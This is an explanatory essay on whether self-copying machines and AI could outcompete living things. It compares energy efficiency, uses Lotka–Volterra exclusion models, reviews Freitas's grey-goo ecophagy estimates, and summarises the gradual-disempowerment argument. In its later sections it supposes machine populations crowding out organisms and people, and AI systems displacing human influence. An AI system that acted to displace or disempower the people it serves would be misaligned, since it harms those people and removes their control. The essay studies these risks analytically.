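We can compare the energy that brains and AI systems use for the same task without estimating how many calculations the brain performs. Google calculated in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues) estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large, efficient services. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A person who spent five minutes on the same reply would use about 8 watt-hours, since a resting adult's whole body runs on about 100 watts. The brain alone would use 1.7 watt-hours.

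AI agents use far more energy. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather examined eight weeks of his logs from the coding agent Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 runs of the model, and about 96% of the tokens processed were earlier material that the agent was reading again. The runs used about 170 kilowatt-hours in total, or 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a plausible range of 60 to 290. Hausfather is a heavy user, and his median session used about 600 watt-hours. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimated only about 41 watt-hours for a median session.

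At 100 watts, a person takes an hour and a half to use as much energy as one of Hausfather's prompts. But people also use energy when they are asleep, on holiday, growing up or retired. Suppose someone lives for 80 years at an average of 100 watts and works 1,800 hours a year for 45 years. That is 70,000 kilowatt-hours of food energy for 81,000 hours of work, or about 0.87 kilowatt-hours per hour worked. Counted this way, the five-minute reply uses 72 watt-hours, 120 times as much as the chatbot's reply. One of Hausfather's prompts uses as much energy as about ten minutes of human work, and an average day of prompts uses as much as about three and a half hours.

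These figures are comparable only if the results are equally good. If an agent needs three attempts, it uses three times the energy, and a person who spends ten minutes checking its work doubles the energy used for a typical prompt. The figures also exclude the energy used to grow, transport and cook food, and the energy that power stations lose in turning fuel into electricity.

When a company replaces a worker with software, the worker still needs food. People use almost no extra energy when they think harder, so while they are alive, AI's energy use adds to the total. The lifetime figure is the right one for comparing populations over generations, because each population has to support all its members and raise their replacements.

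### Training one mind and copying it

Training an AI system takes energy, as raising a person does. According to Ostrovsky, training the final version of Grok 4, a language model released in 2025, took as much energy as 4,000 Americans use in a year. Each American uses roughly 78,000 kilowatt-hours a year, counting all fuels, so the total was about 310 million kilowatt-hours. Raising a person to the age of 20 takes about 17,500 kilowatt-hours of food, so training the model took as much energy as feeding about 18,000 people from birth to that age.

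Developers, however, only have to train the model once. If development takes D watt-hours, the model gives N answers before it becomes obsolete, and each answer takes e watt-hours to produce, the full cost of an answer is

D/N + e

Experiments and abandoned models add to D. Ostrovsky shows that final training runs account for less than a quarter of research computing at three AI companies. If the same held for Grok 4, D would be at least 1.2 trillion watt-hours. Spread over a billion answers, development would add 1.2 kilowatt-hours to each, more than an hour of human work uses. This would fall to 1.2 watt-hours per answer over a trillion answers. A billion people each asking 20 questions a week would reach a trillion in about a year.

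People can't share an upbringing in this way. A surgeon's children don't inherit the surgeon's skill, and every new surgeon needs years of training. People do inherit books and schools, but AI models learn from the same books, so it seems fair to exclude the energy spent writing them from both totals.

Making the hardware takes much less energy than running it. A data centre of the kind NVIDIA describes uses 2.5 kilowatts per chip, or about 88,000 kilowatt-hours over four years.

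Hintze's replicators train each offspring from scratch, so they, like people, would use energy to teach every generation instead of saving it by copying what a parent has already learned.

### Leaves and solar panels

Crops typically store about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them in a year, while commercial solar panels turn more than 20% into electricity. The gap changes once both figures account for what happens to the energy after it is captured.

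In a sunny place that receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day, night and the seasons, a panel with an efficiency of 22% would produce 44 watts per square metre. Heat, dirt and wiring might reduce this to 37. Solar farms leave space between rows so that panels don't shade one another. If the panels cover half the land, they produce about 19 watts per square metre of land. Running machines at night requires batteries. If 60% of the electricity passes through batteries that lose a tenth of it, about 17.5 watts remain. A panel generates as much energy as was used to make it in about a year and may last for 30, so replacing panels takes about 3% of their output. If replacing all the equipment, including batteries, takes 10%, about 16 watts remain, or 8% of the sunlight.

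A crop that stored 1% of sunlight would capture 2 watts per square metre, but people can't eat the stalks and roots, and many fields are bare for part of the year. A good maize harvest of ten tonnes per hectare supplies about half a watt of food energy per square metre, averaged over the year. Solar panels therefore yield roughly 30 times as much usable energy from the same land. Their advantage would be smaller in northern Europe, where winter sunlight is so weak that machines would have to store energy for months.

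This lead in capturing energy could outweigh the brain's probable lead in using it. At half a watt per square metre, a person needs 200 square metres of maize. A solar farm of the same area would supply about 3.2 kilowatts, enough for between 5 × 10¹⁵ and 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at NVIDIA's peak rates. Machines would need less land per mind than people at Carlsmith's low and middle estimates, and more at the high one. However, the maize also powers a body that can move, heal and raise children, while machines would need additional land for robots and factories.

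Another advantage of leaves is that they recover the energy in them much faster than panels do. A square metre of crop leaf contains roughly 50 grams of dry matter, which holds about 0.85 megajoules. A dense crop has about four layers of leaves, so its leaves hold about 3.4 megajoules per square metre of ground. At 2 watts per square metre, the crop captures that much in about 20 days, whereas a panel takes about a year to recover its own energy. Plants can therefore spread faster over empty ground, but panels capture more energy per square metre once they have covered it.

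### Physical limits and present engineering

Most plants can use only roughly the colours of light that people can see, which carry about half the energy in sunlight. They lose much of that energy in making sugar. Plant scientists estimate that crops such as wheat can store at most about 4.6% of the energy in sunlight, and maize and similar plants about 6%. A solar panel with a single light-absorbing material can't convert more than about 33%, though engineers have passed that figure in laboratories by stacking several materials. Better breeding could narrow the gap between crops and panels, but plants would need a different kind of photosynthesis to close it, because their limit comes from how photosynthesis evolved rather than from the physics of sunlight.

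The brain's probable lead in thinking is less secure. A Rubin chip's 8-bit operation uses about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, nearly three million times the 0.32-electronvolt minimum that Cannell's critics give for multiplication. The Climate Brink reports that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. If that continued, chips using 8-bit arithmetic would match the brain at Carlsmith's middle estimate in about six years and at the high estimate in about 19. Conventional chips could reach Cannell's practical limits before then, but software is also improving. Google's median prompt used 33 times less energy than a year earlier.

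The machines' most durable advantage in thinking is that they can copy what they have learned. A child can't inherit a parent's education, and neither better chips nor better food would change that. If brain tissue turned out to be the most efficient hardware, machines might use it too. One participant in the debate over Cannell's claims suggested growing large masses of it for computing. That tissue would contain DNA, and what it learned would be harder to copy than a file.

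## Would machines and organisms compete for the same resources?

A more efficient replicator displaces a less efficient one only where both need the same resource and there isn't enough for both. A solar farm supplies roughly 30 times as much usable energy as a maize field of the same size, but this harms the maize only if the panels go where it would have grown. In a desert or on the Moon, machines could multiply for a long time without taking anything from plants.

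### When one population excludes another

In the early 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, on a regular supply of food. Each species flourished alone. When Gause grew them together, one eventually drove the other extinct. The experiment became the textbook example of competitive exclusion. The losing species could survive if Gause changed the food and water.

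Ecologists describe such contests with the Lotka–Volterra competition equations. For a population of organisms, O, and one of machines, M, they are

dO/dt = r_O × O × (1 − (O + aM)/K_O)

dM/dt = r_M × M × (1 − (M + bO)/K_M)

Each r is a population's growth rate when there is plenty of room, and each K is its carrying capacity, the largest population the environment could support if the other were absent. The number a is the harm that one more unit of machines does to organisms, divided by the harm that one more unit of organisms would do to them, and b is the corresponding ratio for the harm that organisms do to machines. Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, treat these ratios as measures of niche overlap. At 0 the two populations use separate resources, and at 1 each population loses as much from an added unit of the other as from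 an added unit of its own.

*Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* describes a simple test for whether two populations can coexist: each must be able to grow from very small numbers after the other has filled the environment. Organisms pass if K_O is greater than aK_M, and machines pass if K_M is greater than bK_O. If both pass, both persist, and if only one passes, it eliminates the other. *Synthetic Ecosystems* explains that if neither passes, the outcome depends on which is more common at the start.

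Suppose an island could support 100 units of either population alone, where a unit is a fixed amount of energy use. The machines mostly stand on bare rock, so a is only 0.3 and b is 0.2. Organisms pass the test because 100 is greater than 30, and machines pass because 100 is greater than 20. The organisms settle at

O = (K_O − aK_M)/(1 − ab) = 70/0.94 ≈ 74

and the machines, by the same reasoning, at about 85. Organisms lose a quarter of their numbers and then hold steady.

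Now suppose the machines spread onto fertile land, which raises a to 0.9 and b to 0.8, and better panels let the island support 150 units of machines. Organisms would need a carrying capacity above 135 to recover, but theirs is 100, so they die out. If their growth rate on an empty island is 1 a year, their population eventually shrinks at a rate of 0.35 a year, halving about every two years.

The growth rates don't appear in either test. They affect how long exclusion takes, but whether a population can survive depends on overlap and carrying capacity.

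If the competition coefficients a and b are both 1.2 and both carrying capacities are 100, each population harms the other more than it harms itself. According to *Can a More Variable Species Win Interspecific Competition?*, two such populations can't coexist for long in the classical model, and if they are equal competitors, the more numerous one wins. Organisms would start out far more numerous, so a few machines released among them would die out. But people could keep building machines until the machines outnumbered the organisms, after which the machines would win without further help.

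Even a small overlap could threaten organisms, which survive only if a is less than K_O/K_M. If other resources let machines become a thousand times as abundant as organisms, an overlap of just over one part in a thousand would be enough to exclude organisms. Nuclear-powered machines, for example, might each take very little land, but there could be enough of them to take all of it.

Exclusion is less clear-cut in practice than in the model. Dozens of species of plankton live in the same water on a few nutrients, probably in part because conditions change before any species can exclude the others. *Synthetic Ecosystems* adds that populations that spread only locally can sometimes avoid exclusion. Badali and Zilman found that random births and deaths will eventually eliminate one of two coexisting populations. Unless the overlap is complete, though, the time this takes on average grows exponentially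 with population size, so for the world's bacteria it is effectively infinite.

### What each side needs

| Resource | Organisms | Machines | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Mostly places with soil or water | Any stable ground, including desert | Strong on flat, sunny land |
| Sunlight | Plants, algae and whatever eats them | Solar panels, unless machines use another source | Strong if machines rely on solar power |
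| Fresh water | Nearly all life on land | Cooling and chipmaking | Moderate, since air or seawater can do some of the cooling |
| Metals | Traces of iron, zinc and a few others | Large amounts of iron, copper and aluminium | Weak, except where mines destroy habitat |
| Electricity | Only people, for homes, hospitals and industry | Nearly everything machines do | Strong with people, none with other species |
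| Cool surroundings | Few plants or animals survive long above 50°C | Somewhere to get rid of waste heat | Strong if machines warm the whole planet |

Competition for resources also depends on what the machines are made of. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) compares the elements in rock with those in living things. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust but a ten-millionth of the human body, while carbon makes up 0.03% of the crust and 23% of the body. Aluminium machines would have no reason to mine organisms, but for diamond machines of the kind Drexler imagined, organisms would be a rich source of both carbon and energy.

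Sunlight is the most serious overlap because almost all life on the surface depends on it. Drexler warned in 1986 that artificial plants with leaves no better than solar cells could outcompete real ones, "crowding the biosphere with an inedible foliage". When populations compete for a single scarce resource, ecologists expect the one that can maintain itself on the least of it to win. By that rule, organisms have an advantage in dim light. A solar panel that generates the energy used to make it in a year and lasts 30 years needs about a thirtieth of full sunlight to replace itself, with nothing left for robots or computers. Some forest-floor plants and deep-water algae live on a hundredth of full sunlight or less. However, panels could still outcompete plants by shading them, because an opaque panel above a plant takes all of its light.

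People already divert food to machines. Roughly a third of the American maize crop goes into making ethanol, most of which cars burn.

### What data centres take today

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. It put their water consumption at about 560 billion litres a year, roughly 0.01% of the fresh water people withdraw. Local shares can be much larger. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024.

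Data centres take up little land, but their power supply could take up far more. In 2025 Meta was developing a data centre site in Louisiana that covered about nine square kilometres and might eventually draw five gigawatts. A solar farm producing 16 watts per square metre would need to cover more than 300 square kilometres to supply it. Solar farms supplying all the world's data centres in 2024 would have covered about 3,000 square kilometres, or 0.002% of the world's land.

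That small share is a poor guide to the distant future. The agency's forecast implies a doubling about every five years. If the doubling continued and all the power came from solar farms, the farms would cover all the land on Earth in less than 80 years. Nobody expects this, because people would object and chips are becoming more efficient.

Competition for chips is already intense. The consultancy Deloitte reported in July 2026 (Kusters et al.) that the cost of one common kind of memory for AI servers had roughly doubled in the first quarter of the year. Manufacturers were shifting production from ordinary memory to the kinds that AI data centres need, and expected no new supply until 2029 or 2030. Buyers of phones and personal computers would probably pay more. Deloitte expected memory sales to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, up from $230 billion in 2025.

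Hintze cites an article and suggests that AI and people have arguably begun competing for chips and energy, but admits that nobody can say whether evolving AI would share a niche with humans. The article supports the claim about chips but doesn't discuss energy. The chip shortage is mostly a contest between people who want AI and people who want other electronics. No other species uses memory chips, and people can live without them. Electricity is closer to a biological necessity, since modern farms and water supplies depend on it.

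### Room in space and in deep rock

In *Pan-Evo*, the biologist Sherwin (2024) expects competition to be mild because humans and machines suit different places. People need plenty of water and oxygen, and their food plants need carbon dioxide. All three substances can damage machines. Engineers can build machines to withstand much wider ranges of temperature and radiation than people can. Sherwin therefore thinks truly intelligent machines would mostly seek out places like the Moon and Mars.

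Space has more energy. A panel in continuous sunlight near the Earth receives almost seven times as much as one in a sunny place on the ground, and the Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Google said in November 2025 that it planned to launch two test satellites carrying AI chips by early 2027. Cooling is difficult despite the cold of space, because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. Each square metre of a flat radiator at 27°C gives off at most about 920 watts from its two faces combined, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiator.

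But populations spread beyond the places that suit them best. Most plants would do better in the tropics than in the Arctic, but some grow in the Arctic because there is room for them. Machines that flourished on the Moon could still send copies to any part of the Earth where they could at least replace their losses. They would also start on Earth, near the mines and chip factories.

A large enough population of machines in space could harm organisms without landing on Earth. If machines surrounded the Sun and captured 99% of its light, the Earth would freeze unless they left a gap. The gap would reduce their energy by less than a billionth, so machines that cared at all about life could easily leave it. But natural selection wouldn't preserve the gap by itself, because any machine that moved into it would gain sunlight.

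Microbes deep in rock would be much harder to displace. Bacteria live at least three kilometres down, and some live on hydrogen from reactions in the rock. Freitas calculates that radioactivity in ordinary rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while designs for molecular machines need at least 100,000 watts. Machines would therefore gain little by occupying the rock. Heat from the surface would also reach the microbes slowly, since it takes about 30,000 years to travel a kilometre through rock.

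Machines could reach deep microbes by bringing their own energy and digging, but those microbes would probably outlast everything on the surface. Freitas calculates that solar-powered machines turning rock into copies of themselves across all of the Earth's land would take 2.6 years to convert the top centimetre. At that rate, they would take almost 800,000 years to get three kilometres down. Freitas thought bacteria might make up nearly half of all living matter, but a 2018 census by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo lowered this estimate to about 15%.

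### How fast could tiny machines eat the biosphere?

Freitas's main subject is "ecophagy", in which tiny machines consume living things and turn them into more machines. The calculation begins without any limit on heat:

1. The smallest plausible machine has about 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and takes about 100 seconds to build its own mass of new machinery.
2. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Less than a quarter of this is carbon, so it could supply at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon machines.
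3. Going from one machine to that total means growing by a factor of 7 × 10³². If new parts start work immediately, this takes 100 × ln(7 × 10³²) seconds, or just over two hours.

Distance would slow the machines' spread. Drifting on a wind of 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single place, although releasing them at a million places could cut this to 40 minutes. Shortages of particular elements could also slow copying. Some of Drexler's designs contain so much sulphur that copying might take 41 times as long.

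Heat is the tightest limit on how fast the machines could multiply. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machines releases about 100 megajoules. If the final doubling took 1,000 seconds, the Earth's surface would reach about 2,000 kelvin, which would burn the remaining plants and any diamond machines. To keep the warming to 4°C, which Freitas thought people would notice at once, the machines' growth would have to take about 20 months.

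A short calculation reproduces this figure. Releasing 100 megajoules for each of the 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter gives 5 × 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months, this heat equals about 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. A planet's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it radiates, so 5% more power raises it by about 1.3%, or roughly 4°C. But Freitas seems to have counted the heat for every kilogram of living matter, although less than a quarter could become machines. Counting only the machines would shorten the 20 months to five or less, which is still long enough for people to notice but leaves them much less time to respond.

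Larger machines would face the same limit if they used nuclear power or energy from space. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and Freitas's 4°C of warming corresponds to almost 500 times as much. An industry that started at today's level and doubled every year would reach that level in about nine years. Lovelock's machines would have to stop growing or move their industry elsewhere to keep the planet cool. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the Earth anyway.

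Freitas also considers machines that float in the air and live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. They wouldn't consume organisms, but they could starve plants of sunlight. If they were already spread around the world, they could block 1% of sunlight in less than two days and all of it about three and a half hours later. They would then shade one another, which would end their exponential growth.

Freitas concluded that every scenario allowed early detection. He recommended monitoring the Earth's surface by satellite and banning experiments with self-copying hardware that can forage for itself. Detection helps only if someone can still act on it. If AI systems ran the satellites and the defences, people would be relying on those systems to stop other machines.

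Both Freitas and Drexler came to regard an accident as unlikely. Freitas thought machines that could eat the whole biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort to build. Drexler wrote in 2004 that the grey goo scenario had become an "obsolete distraction". Factories that don't copy themselves work better, he argued, so nobody has a reason to build anything like a runaway replicator. He said that no physical law forbids such machines, but that the greater danger is what people choose to do with powerful technology when they compete with one another.

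### Precedents in nature

Machines could harm organisms through their waste, such as heat, even if the two needed different resources. Cyanobacteria harmed other microbes this way. The oxygen they released, which began to build up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago, poisoned other microbes whether or not they competed with cyanobacteria for food.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compares AIs to an invasive species that could outcompete humans. Invasive species have contributed to about 60% of recorded extinctions, according to a 2023 assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body on biodiversity. But the most destructive tend to be predators and diseases. The brown tree snake wiped out most of the native forest birds on Guam by eating them. New Zealand has about 2,000 native plant species and roughly as many foreign ones growing wild, but only a handful of the native species have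 died out. Foreign plants that compete with native ones for light and soil usually make them rarer without eliminating them. The comparison therefore gives more reason to worry about machines that would consume or kill organisms than about machines that would only compete with them for resources.

Large mammals disappeared from much of the world after humans arrived. North America lost about 70% of its genera of large mammals and Africa only about 20%, perhaps because African animals had evolved alongside people. Researchers still disagree about how much of the loss was due to climate. Hunters could exterminate grazing animals without competing with them for grass or killing many at a time. If a population of 10,000 can grow by at most 3% a year and hunters take 4%, it will dwindle to a single animal in about 900 years. Mice and insects breed fast enough to withstand such losses. This is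 the best precedent for a more intelligent species causing extinctions, and it suggests that humans, who are large and breed slowly, would be at much greater risk than most life.

Parasites can evolve to spare their hosts. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because rabbits that lived longer had more time to spread them. This supports the view that machines would benefit from keeping people alive while they needed them. But the milder strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected, and a parasite that can live on several hosts depends less on the survival of any one of them. A fungus that can survive on hardy frogs has probably driven about 90 amphibian species extinct. Machines would likewise depend less on people if other machines could do people's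 work.

### Horses, wages and land

Tractors and trucks replaced most American working horses without competing with them for food. In the 1910s, horses and mules consumed the crops from about a quarter of the country's harvested land, while tractors ran on petroleum. Horses and tractors competed for farmers' money. Farmers decided how many horses to breed, so the number of horses depended on what their work was worth rather than on how much hay the land could grow. When engines did the work more cheaply, farmers stopped breeding horses and planted other crops. Tractors did not have to reproduce for this to happen, and nobody set out to get rid of horses.

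The remaining horses found another niche. The United States now has more than six million horses, about twice as many as in 1960, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that something similar could happen to people without any AI system seizing power. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to serve people even when nobody forces them to. As AI takes over the work, those reasons weaken. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence in others, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to influence the institutions their lives depend on.

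Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, so they could tax AI companies and live on the proceeds even if nobody would pay for their labour. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such protections would last, because they depend on governments that would no longer need their citizens, and a country that slowed down to protect its people might fall behind others. Their argument resembles Hendrycks's argument about competition, but it doesn't depend on AI systems becoming selfish or even evolving.

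Machines could compete with people for farmland by making it more profitable to produce electricity than food. Two hundred square metres of maize produce about 0.2 tonnes a year, enough to feed one person and worth $40 at $200 a tonne. Solar panels on the same land could supply 3.2 kilowatts, or about 28,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth $1,400 at five cents each before the cost of the equipment. A landowner who cared only about income would often choose the panels, and growing demand from AI would strengthen the incentive. There is currently enough land for both. Feeding eight billion people on maize alone would take only about 1% of the world's land, which a rich machine economy could easily spare. People would keep that land only while they owned it, could pay for its crops or could pass laws to protect it. Other species can do none of these things, so how much land they kept would depend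 on whoever controlled it.
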